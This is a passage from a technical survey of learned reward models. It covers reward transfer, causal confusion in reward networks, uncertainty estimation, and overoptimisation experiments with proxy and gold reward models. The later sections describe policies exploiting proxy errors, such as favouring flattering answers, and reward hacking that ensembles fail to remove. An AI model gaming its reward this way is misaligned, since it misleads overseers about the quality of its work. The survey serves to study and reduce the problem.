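A learned reward that works in one changed environment may still fail in the next. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) illustrates this with a vehicle that has to balance short paths against smooth ones. The user gives both features a weight of 0.5. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 for length and 0.6 for smoothness, and estimate B has the reverse, so both are equally close to the user's true weights.

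| Estimate | Reward lost on the first task | Reward lost with the goal moved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.52 | 0 |

Anyone who tested only on the first task would choose A, the worse estimate for the second. As the weights change gradually, the best path often stays the same and then switches abruptly to another, at weights that differ between tasks.

They measured how common this is by drawing 100 random sets of weights, then treating each in turn as the user's and the rest as estimates. The correlation between an estimate's score in training tasks and its score in test tasks averaged 0.44 for the vehicle, 0.48 for a driving simulator and 0.80 for a robot arm that serves drinks. Individual correlations ranged from −0.57 to 1. The experiment involved no learning, so it measures how well scores carry over between tasks, not how good any learning method is.

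### Looking inside a reward network

Training a relearner for every possible environment would take too long, so some researchers have tried to inspect the reward network instead. They look for causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that accompanies good behaviour without being the reason for it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A learner might conclude that braking is good when the light is on, although the driver braked for another reason. Data from ordinary driving can't correct the mistake, because the light and the braking always occur together.

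Michaud and colleagues inspected their networks with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the reward, and counterfactuals, which are artificial images made to test a guess about what the network does. They trained the networks on the true reward instead of human judgements, which should have made the task easier.

In a small grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a green goal square in one of two corners. The reward network received the images before and after each move. Computing the reward properly required both, since the first showed where the goal was and the second showed whether the agent now covered it. The saliency map showed that the network made little use of the first image. The researchers guessed that its output depended on whether any goal was still visible after the move, since the agent hides the goal when it arrives.

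Tests on altered images confirmed the guess. The network gave a reward near 1 when the goal was deleted from the image, although the agent had reached nothing. When there were goals in both corners and the agent reached one of them, the reward was about 0.

In a world with two goals, a policy trained on the learned reward earned almost exactly as much true reward as one trained on the true reward, even though the network had looked certain to fail there. The learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. The reward values had changed a lot, but the comparisons that determine the best policy had not. Similarly, multiplying every reward by 100 would change every output without changing any decision. Swapping the rewards of the two best states could change the decision with only a small change in the outputs. Saliency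 maps treat all changes in output alike, so they predict transfer poorly.

The same network could fail badly in another environment. If that environment contained an object that destroyed all the goals, the agent would head for it, because the network gives a high reward when no goal is visible.

Results from two Atari games were just as hard to predict by inspection. In Breakout, the network responded to the ball, which seems sensible. In Seaquest, it responded to the score display, and its output became very noisy when the researchers removed the display. They then trained new policies with and without the display.

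| Game | True return, trained on the true reward | True return, trained on the learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Inspection suggested that the Seaquest reward would degrade more, but its share of the true-reward baseline rose after the loss of its main cue. The table has no error margins, so small differences may be chance. Inspection is still useful for identifying what a network depends on and for designing environments, like the one with the goal-destroying object, where a relearning test would reveal the flaw.

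### Rewards for robot arms and unfamiliar objects

In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) reused rewards on a much larger scale, with simulated robot arms. They learned a reward for picking up and placing 74 objects, froze it, and trained new policies on 1,600 other objects. They did the same with faucets (10 for learning the reward, 50 for testing it) and cabinet doors (4 and 6). For objects and faucets, policies trained on the learned reward did about as well as policies trained on rewards hand-written by experts.

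Their discriminators learn to separate successful attempts from failed ones, instead of the expert's from the agent's. That difference doesn't disappear as the agent improves, and the method keeps old failures in its data. It also divides each task into stages, such as grasping the object and moving it to the goal. In stage k the reward is

R = k + ⅓ × tanh(output of the discriminator for stage k).

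The tanh function outputs values between −1 and 1, so the reward stays below 1.33 in stage 1 and above 1.67 in stage 2. Discriminator errors on an unfamiliar object, however large, therefore can't make a step in stage 1 score higher than a step in stage 2.

This protection comes from outside the learned reward, because the simulator also provides the true stage in the new tasks. With only one stage, the learned reward failed to train policies for new objects. A rival method that learned a reward only from recorded data, without letting an agent try it out, had no success in any of the three kinds of task. *DrS* is therefore good evidence that a learned reward can guide a policy within correctly identified stages, but weaker evidence that it transfers by itself.

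Newer reward models are meant to work for any task. They take a video of a robot and an instruction such as "stack the cups", and estimate how far the task has progressed. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these models on robot data held out from the training of its own model. The first column measures how well the estimates follow the true order of moments in a video. The second is the share of pairs of attempts that the model ranked correctly minus the share it ranked wrongly.

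| Reward model | Order in time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Cosmos-Reward | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| FIERCE | 0.96 | 0.66 |

A ranking score of 0.66 means that the model orders 83 per cent of pairs correctly if there are no ties. Cosmos-Reward tracks progress within a video almost perfectly but is much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one, which matters more for training a beginner policy. The base models behind these systems may also have been trained on similar scenes, so the data may be more familiar to them than it seems.

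Even an accurate estimate of progress can mislead. Tan and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a crooked plug towards a socket. The plug gets closer but is also more likely to jam, and pulling it back to straighten it would look like lost progress. Their model therefore also predicts the risk of failure. On held-out tasks in a simulated benchmark, the model gave a failed attempt a higher risk than a successful one 82 per cent of the time when it saw the whole attempt, and 69 per cent of the time when it saw only the first half.

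The researchers combine this model's estimates with a separate check of whether each attempt succeeded, and the result of that check enters the reward directly. The progress estimate enters as a potential, so its errors can slow learning but don't change which policy is best. The predicted risk of failure does change the objective, as the researchers acknowledge, so its errors can change which policy is best. They also update the model with new attempts as the policy improves, so new failures can correct it. They trained only one policy per task and condition, so a difference between two conditions could be due to chance.

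### What simulation leaves open

In most of these experiments, a program took the place of the person. The comparisons in HalfCheetah followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the experts that AIRL and f-IRL imitated had been trained on the true reward. If a learned reward fails even with such ideal feedback, that is strong evidence of a problem. As in the gridworlds, a success is weaker evidence that the method works, because real people may not follow the model.

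The researchers also chose which changes to test. They shortened legs, moved walls and altered gravity, and each change left the true reward simple enough to write down. A household robot would meet many changes at once, including some that nobody thought to simulate. Ni and colleagues expect their method to work on physical robots because a similar method already has, but they tested it only in simulation.

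Experiments on physical robots can answer part of the question. Tan and colleagues trained a real arm to put a peg in a hole and to stack cups. It is easy to check whether the peg is in the hole, but harder to check whether the owner would have minded any scratches. Researchers don't know a real user's true reward, so they usually test whether the learned reward predicts choices held out of training. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that the result then depends on which choices are in the test set.

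## Tests of language reward models' uncertainty on held-out preferences

Researchers usually test a language reward model on held-out preferences, which are comparisons made by people or other language models and left out of the reward model's training data. To test the model's uncertainty, they also check whether it is higher on the comparisons the model gets wrong.

### From a language model to a reward model

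A language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its final layer uses the embedding to predict the next word. To make a reward model, an engineer replaces the final layer with a head that outputs one number. The simplest head computes a weighted sum, r = θ·z, where z is the embedding of the prompt and answer together and θ is the list of weights. Training then minimises the average of

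−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

which fits the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons. If the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the comparison adds 0.13 to the total. If it scores 2 lower, the comparison adds 2.13.

The result is a point estimate. The table lists the common ways of adding uncertainty to it.

| Method | What varies | Kind of uncertainty |
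|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | The whole network | Epistemic |
| Several small heads | The heads on one shared network | Epistemic |
| Several low-rank adapters | Small sets of extra weights in the network's layers | Epistemic |
| Dropout at test time | Which parts of the embedding are switched off | Epistemic |
| Laplace approximation | The weights of the last layer | Epistemic |
| Head that predicts a mean and a variance | The reward itself | Aleatoric |

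The first four methods produce several rewards for each answer and use their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained separate models by copying one pretrained language model several times, giving each copy a new random head and fine-tuning every layer. They trained each copy on a random half of the comparisons and counted each of those comparisons twice.

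Because training many full networks takes a lot of computation, *RewardUQ* tested 20 small heads on one frozen network. One optional penalty keeps each head near its own random starting weights, so the heads don't become too alike. Another centres the rewards on zero, because differences between the heads' zero points would otherwise look like disagreement. For the adapter method, the researchers trained eight adapters, which are small matrices added to the layers of a frozen network.

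Their dropout method starts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or a reward head. The method bases an answer's reward on how much more probable training has made that answer. To measure uncertainty, the researchers switched off random parts of the embedding 20 times and recomputed the reward each time.

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior over the last layer's weights as a normal distribution centred on the best fit. The standard deviation of an answer's reward is then

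u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = cI + Σ w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, the sum runs over all comparisons, and cI comes from the prior. The weight w is largest for near-ties, but *RewardUQ* leaves it out to save computation. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for politeness and one for the use of tables. If the compared answers often differed in politeness but rarely in their use of tables, H might have diagonal entries of 100 for politeness and 1 for tables, with 0 elsewhere. A polite answer with z = (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and an answer that uses tables, with z = (0, 1), has an uncertainty of 1.

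Without the weights, H depends on which answers people compared but not on which ones they preferred, so the uncertainty is the same whether they all agreed or split evenly. Methods that freeze the network also treat its embeddings as correct, as Bayesian REX does in the Atari experiments.

A head that predicts a mean and a variance models the reward itself as random, for example because readers differ. This noise moves predicted preferences towards 50 per cent, so a 70 per cent preference could come from a small difference in mean reward with little noise or a larger difference with more noise.

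*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) also uses two outputs, but for epistemic uncertainty. The model reads example preferences, then predicts a distribution over the probability that one answer beats another. One output sets the distribution's mean and the other sets its concentration, τ. With a mean of 0.8, the standard deviation falls from 0.18 at τ = 4 to 0.04 at τ = 99. Adding examples raised the model's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent. But with the paper's uniform prior, the training objective is lowest at τ = 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples and λ is a training setting. The model's confidence should therefore depend mainly on how many examples it has read, and may not fall when the answers are unfamiliar.

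### Accuracy, calibration and confident mistakes

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Expected calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group the predictions by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

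| Stated confidence | Pairs | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 (65%) | 5 points |

The accuracy is 68 per cent, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. A low calibration error alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave every pair a probability of 50 per cent would have an error of 0 but would not predict which response people prefer.

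Neither measure uses the epistemic uncertainty u, so *RewardUQ* adds one that does. It draws an interval around each reward, for example 2u on either side, and counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. If the rewards are 3 and 1 and both uncertainties are 0.4, the intervals run from 2.2 to 3.8 and from 0.2 to 1.8, so the prediction is confident. With uncertainties of 0.6, the intervals overlap.

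Suppose 30 of the 100 predictions are confident and 5 of those are wrong. The share of confident mistakes is then 5 per cent. Anyone could reduce it to zero by making the intervals very wide, so *RewardUQ* also counts confident correct predictions, here 25 per cent, and combines the two in a ranking score between −1 and 1:

25/(68 + 0.2 × 32) − 5/(32 + 0.2 × 68) = 0.34 − 0.11 = 0.23.

The researchers chose the factor of 0.2. A higher value would give more weight to accuracy and less to whether confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

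### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compared small heads, adapters, dropout and the Laplace approximation. The researchers trained each on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (about 77,000) and the set for the Tulu 3 model (about 273,000). They started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions with up to 8 billion parameters whose developers had already tuned them on 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

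The Laplace approximation had the best ranking score in most settings but did worse than small heads after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method, and models already tuned for reward prediction did better than general ones. Starting from a tuned model helped the Laplace approximation and small heads most, because they can't change the embeddings. With a general starting model, adapters and dropout did better than those two methods. Most earlier studies had started from general models, and the researchers suggest that tuned ones could have improved those studies' results.

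Adding parameters improved the ranking score less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. As models grew, confident correct predictions increased faster than confident mistakes decreased. Smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50 per cent, but they were also slightly overconfident when they were more certain.

Calibration error was usually below 10 points for all four methods. The researchers also checked the upper and lower limits on each predicted preference, which were usually calibrated too. But only limits that are too narrow can fail that check, so very wide ones always pass. The limits were 2u on either side for small heads and dropout but 0.5u for the Laplace approximation, so "confident" didn't mean quite the same thing across methods.

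### Why disagreement is a weak guide to error

A reward model can be well calibrated overall even if its uncertainty estimates don't show which of its predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving found this in 2022 with models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. They trained the models on people's comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The models agreed with the human choice in only 61 to 65 per cent of held-out pairs, but their predicted probabilities were close to the actual frequencies.

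Human choices don't reveal the true probability behind each answer, so Gleave and Irving made an artificial test where they knew that probability. They trained one model on all the comparisons and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They then drew new labels from those predictions and trained an ensemble on part of the data. For each pair, they compared the disagreement among the ensemble's members to the ensemble's error.

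The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42, disagreement explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in error. Giving each member a different random sample of the data made no significant difference.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same language model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it changes the pretrained model only slightly, but this also limits how much the members can disagree. They suggested pretraining several language models or finding methods that work with similar members. They also thought, from the trend in their results, that thousands of members might be enough.

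### Choosing which answers to label

Good estimates of uncertainty should help researchers decide which pairs people label next. Christiano and colleagues had found that asking about clips on which the ensemble disagreed helped in around three quarters of their robot and Atari tasks. Gleave and Irving tried this with summaries. A model with 417 million parameters repeatedly chose one of 16 random pairs until it had 4,096 labels. They compared three rules:

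- Choose the pair on which the model is closest to 50 per cent.
- Choose the pair on which the ensemble members disagree most.
- Pick a random member and choose the pair it scores highest.

None of the three rules was significantly better than random choice over five runs. The first probably failed because it favours pairs on which people disagree. The other two depend on disagreement within the ensemble, which predicted its errors poorly. The experiment covered only one task, and selection was limited to existing summaries, though new ones might have been more informative.

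Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report better results in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 language models write answers, and an ensemble of small heads estimates each answer's reward and uncertainty. The program selects two answers, a large language model labels the better one, and the ensemble trains on the result. The researchers compared nine ways of selecting the two answers, and two new ones that look for a large difference in quality worked best. One draws two random reward functions from the ensemble's distribution, then pairs the best answer under one with the worst answer under the other. The resulting data matched or beat earlier datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels.

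Both new methods did better than a rule that selected pairs for their uncertainty alone, so this result doesn't show that the most uncertain pairs are the best ones to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties instead of large differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label provides about the difference in reward is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. That is 0.25 for a tie and 0.09 when 90 per cent of people prefer one answer. But the calculation assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Large differences have better experimental support here, since Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing such pairs improved both reward models and language models trained on the data.

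*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active choice of preference pairs during DPO, with answers written by the model being trained. The method first selected prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then pairs with a large estimated difference in reward. It had little or no advantage over random choice, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

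Active choice did help when training was unstable. In one test with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random choice of pairs, because some runs collapsed, but hardly changed with active choice. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They think random pairs worked well because the model's own answers were already informative. Melikidze and colleagues drew answers from 30 models, whose quality probably varied more, so selecting pairs could help more.

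An engineer can also use a reward model's uncertainty to decide when to consult another model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about to a stronger language model during training and uses that model's judgments immediately.

### Unfamiliar prompts and answers

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on less familiar pairs. They took a publicly available model trained on English summaries and machine-translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. They averaged the results over the three languages.

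| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the answers did much more harm than translating the prompts. In another test, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced random words. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than expected. The prompt contains the text to be summarised, so the model must often have judged a summary by features unrelated to its faithfulness to that text.

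When the researchers changed a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration became even better than on the original answers. That improvement may be of little practical use, because when both answers are mostly random words, neither may be better, and a model can then be well calibrated just by giving probabilities near 50 per cent. The overconfidence on slightly unfamiliar answers is a bigger concern, and the translated answers showed a similar pattern.

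### New languages

Later work also found lower accuracy outside English. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tested a reward derived from a language model trained on English preferences. The reward ranked 71 per cent of pairs correctly in English, 69 per cent in French, 67 per cent in German, 62 per cent in Russian and 61 per cent in Spanish.

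The best recent evidence on confidence comes from decision models, which are related to reward models and give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them. Their accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower in 13 other languages than in English on the same questions, but their confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

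Differences in calibration between languages matter if software acts only on answers above a confidence threshold. A threshold that gave 95 per cent accuracy in English gave 90 per cent in Tamil, so the error rate doubled. Rescaling the confidence with 500 labelled examples per language reduced the overall calibration error from 4.1 to 2.9 points.

Engineers who use a language model to translate a test could underestimate how much accuracy models lose in other languages. On one reading test, the models' accuracy in Tamil was 15.3 points below English when people had translated the questions, but only 6.2 points below when a language model had. A language model's translations may stay closer to the English original, which would make them easier for the models.

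### New datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained a small model on the original labels, used it to label further pairs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those new labels. They then compared this model with one of the same size trained directly on the original labels.

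With the standard training method, the accuracy gap averaged 1.0 point on held-out pairs from the same dataset and 6.4 points on the other datasets. The researchers attribute about 1.2 points of the larger gap to the small model's labels. They attribute the remaining 5.2 points to the change of dataset, so that part would remain even with the original labels. A method that keeps the network's internal representations close to the pretrained ones reduced the gap on other datasets to 5.5 points.

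The datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles and labelling instructions all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. People labelling two datasets may also have had different preferences. The reward model would then have learned the first group's preferences correctly but still failed to predict the second group's, and low uncertainty about the first group's preferences would be weak evidence about the second's.

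### New wording

A reward model can also fail when only the wording or layout changes. For *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. For example, they paraphrased text, put it in quotation marks, added typing errors or renamed variables in code. The accuracy of the ten leading reward models they tested often fell substantially, in some cases below chance.

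In RewardBench's maths questions, the correct solution always gives its result in a box and the wrong one under the heading "Answer", so a reward model can learn the shortcut of judging by format. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent. An ensemble wouldn't reveal the shortcut if all its members had learned it.

Among the seven models that score each answer directly, the one that was most accurate on the original text lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations. *RewardUQ* compared methods on RewardBench, so its ranking might also change on altered text.

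Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table compares this model with a standard one on the original and altered questions.

| Questions | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
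| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced accuracy on the original questions but raised it on the altered ones, except for safety. The training examples contained only paraphrases, but the penalty also helped with many other kinds of changes. An engineer who looked only at the original benchmark would have chosen the standard model every time.

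### Answers that no test set contains

All these tests use answers written or altered beforehand. Training a policy on the reward model produces new answers and favours those that score highest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting problem a reward-model generalisation gap, the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that ensembles make reward models more robust to such changes in distribution but leave some weaknesses that a policy can exploit.

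A held-out test can miss these weaknesses if they affect few answers. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, or 5,970 answers. If a reward model badly overrates a style found in one answer in 100,000, a random test set of that size has a 94 per cent chance of containing no answer in that style.

Even if the test set contains such answers, calibration error is an average, so it can hide rare mistakes, as the average reward error did in Fluri and colleagues' example. A good score therefore shows that the uncertainty is right for typical answers, but not necessarily for the highest-scoring ones, where a cautious policy depends on it.

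LeVine and colleagues tested a method for detecting unfamiliar answers that treats a pair as unfamiliar when both answers have low rewards. It gave translated answers a higher unfamiliarity score than English ones about 73 per cent of the time. But a policy trained on the reward model produces answers with high rewards, so the method would treat answers that the reward model overrates as especially familiar.

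*RewardUQ* does not train policies, because the details of that training could hide differences between the uncertainty estimates. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that engineers who do train policies monitor the reward model's calibration throughout training and examine the answers with the most extreme rewards.

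## Experiments that optimise language models against uncertain rewards

To find out how much a reward model's errors matter, researchers have to train a policy on it and judge the policy's answers. People would have to judge thousands of new answers at every stage of training, so most experiments use a second reward model instead.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for these experiments:

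1. Choose a large reward model, the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth.
2. Have the gold model label pairs of answers.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels.
4. Optimise a policy against the proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and track both scores.

Researchers plot the scores against the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is the average of log(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability) over the policy's answers. Best-of-N reaches a divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Its curves in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) usually end at 150, which best-of-N could reach only with more than 10⁶⁵ answers.

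These experiments use a gold model instead of a person, so they can't detect errors that the proxy shares with it. The choice of gold model also matters. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two judge models from different families. The judges' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a policy that improved by one judge's scores could get worse by the other's.

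### How the gold score rises and falls

Suppose a model gives ordinary answers 90 per cent of the time, good answers 9.9 per cent and flattering answers 0.1 per cent. Their gold scores are 0, 1 and −1 respectively. The proxy scores the first two correctly but gives flattering answers a 3. If λ is the strength of the pull towards the starting model, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(proxy score ÷ λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

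| Pull λ | Share of flattering answers | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 86% | 2.68 | −0.75 |

As the pull weakens, the policy first gives more good answers, and both scores rise. Flattering answers then crowd out the good ones, causing overoptimisation, in which the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

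Gao and colleagues found that simple curves predict the gold score well. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL distance, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and the amount of training data. The gain is largest at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at a KL distance about 7.4 times as large. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, the gold score peaks at a distance of 55 and is back at its starting level at about 400.

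Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy further from the starting model than best-of-N does for the same improvement or the same amount of overoptimisation. Larger policies scored higher overall but gained less from training. They overoptimised about as much as smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance from the starting model.

Their most surprising result was that, at a given distance, the KL penalty, the standard precaution against overoptimisation, raised the policy's proxy score but didn't measurably improve its gold score. In their setup, the penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early.

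Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

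In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a scaling law that includes the amount of preference data. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results and held across proxy sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods.

An engineer can also predict the gold score without training a policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling answers from the starting model, scoring them with both reward models and reweighting them as in the table. In the paper's experiments, 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in a single reward. But rare errors are easy to miss. In the example, 1,000 samples would contain no flattering answers 37 per cent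 of the time, and the prediction would then show no overoptimisation.

### Ensembles of proxies

An engineer who trains several proxies can average their scores, use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with best-of-N and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

One PPO experiment used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, training labels with 25 per cent noise, and a small KL penalty of 0.01. With ensembles, gold scores stayed close to their best level for 10,000 training steps. The ensembles also helped when 35 per cent of the labels were noisy. The researchers concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, and that performance would apparently stay near its best however long training continued.

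*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a policy against one reward model may not improve the policy's score under another trained on the same data, so some of the gain comes from exploiting the first model's peculiarities. Ensembles of reward models reduced this problem, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing among finished answers, but didn't eliminate it.

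They also tested Gleave and Irving's suggestion to pretrain several language models instead of fine-tuning copies of one. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. But some kinds of reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they tested different kinds of errors. If the people who label answers tend to favour long ones, every proxy trained on their labels can learn that bias, whereas random label noise doesn't give every proxy the same bias.

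### What averaging can't remove

Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ. The error of the average of K members then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.68σ² |
| 20 | 0.05σ² | 0.62σ² |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.60σ² |

At ρ = 0.6, five members reduce error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would, and adding more members can never match more than 1.7 independent ones. Pretraining the members differently probably helps because it lowers ρ.

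Disagreement among ensemble members measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. Afrin and Shihab proved that, for members on a common scale, the average squared difference from the ensemble's mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K. With five members and ρ = 0.6, disagreement is 0.32σ², which is exactly what averaging removes from the original σ², and it gives no information about the remaining 0.68σ².

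They also proved that scores alone can't show whether the judges share an error. If five judges all give an answer a 9, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and all five overrate it by 5. An engineer needs outside evidence of quality to tell which is true.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a similar result for training. As an ensemble of K reward models grows, the policy optimised against it approaches the policy optimised against the average of all the reward models that could have been in it. The remaining gap in gold score shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if that average equals the gold reward, but if the average is biased, a larger ensemble reproduces the bias more closely.

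In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four real reward models had an effective size of about 1.5, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. The true effective size may have been larger, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four models share.

They also tested five judges on school maths problems, whose answers are easy to check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and only 3 per cent were correct. At least one of the 32 was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems.

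| Rule for combining scores | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 of 120 |
| Average of five judges | 12 of 120 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 13 of 120 |
| Average minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 of 120 |

Five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did on average, and their scores overstated the quality of the selected answers less, but they still missed most of the available correct answers. Scoring with five judges also takes about five times as much computation as scoring with one. The cautious rules did better than the plain average on only one problem, which could easily be chance.

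### Uncertainty from a single network

The Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty from one network instead of several. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied it to the weights of low-rank adapters inside the network's layers. A simpler version covers only the weights of the last layer. Hahami and colleagues note that last-layer methods need only one pass through the network and a multiplication whose size grows with the square of the embedding's length. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that is about 17 million multiplications per answer, compared with billions for a pass through another reward model with several billion parameters.

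The resulting distribution over rewards is normal, so an engineer can use the simple variance penalty without estimating the variance from a few ensemble members.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) saves computation in another way, by averaging the weights of several reward models into one network that takes no longer to run than any of the originals. For a single linear layer, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the scores. In a deep network, the two results are close only if the models' weights are compatible, as they often are when the models start from the same pretrained network.

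That requirement makes it hard to average the weights of models with different pretraining, the kind of variation that Eisenstein and colleagues found most helpful. The averaged network also gives only one score per answer, so it provides no measure of disagreement to use as a penalty.

### A stronger pull on uncertain answers

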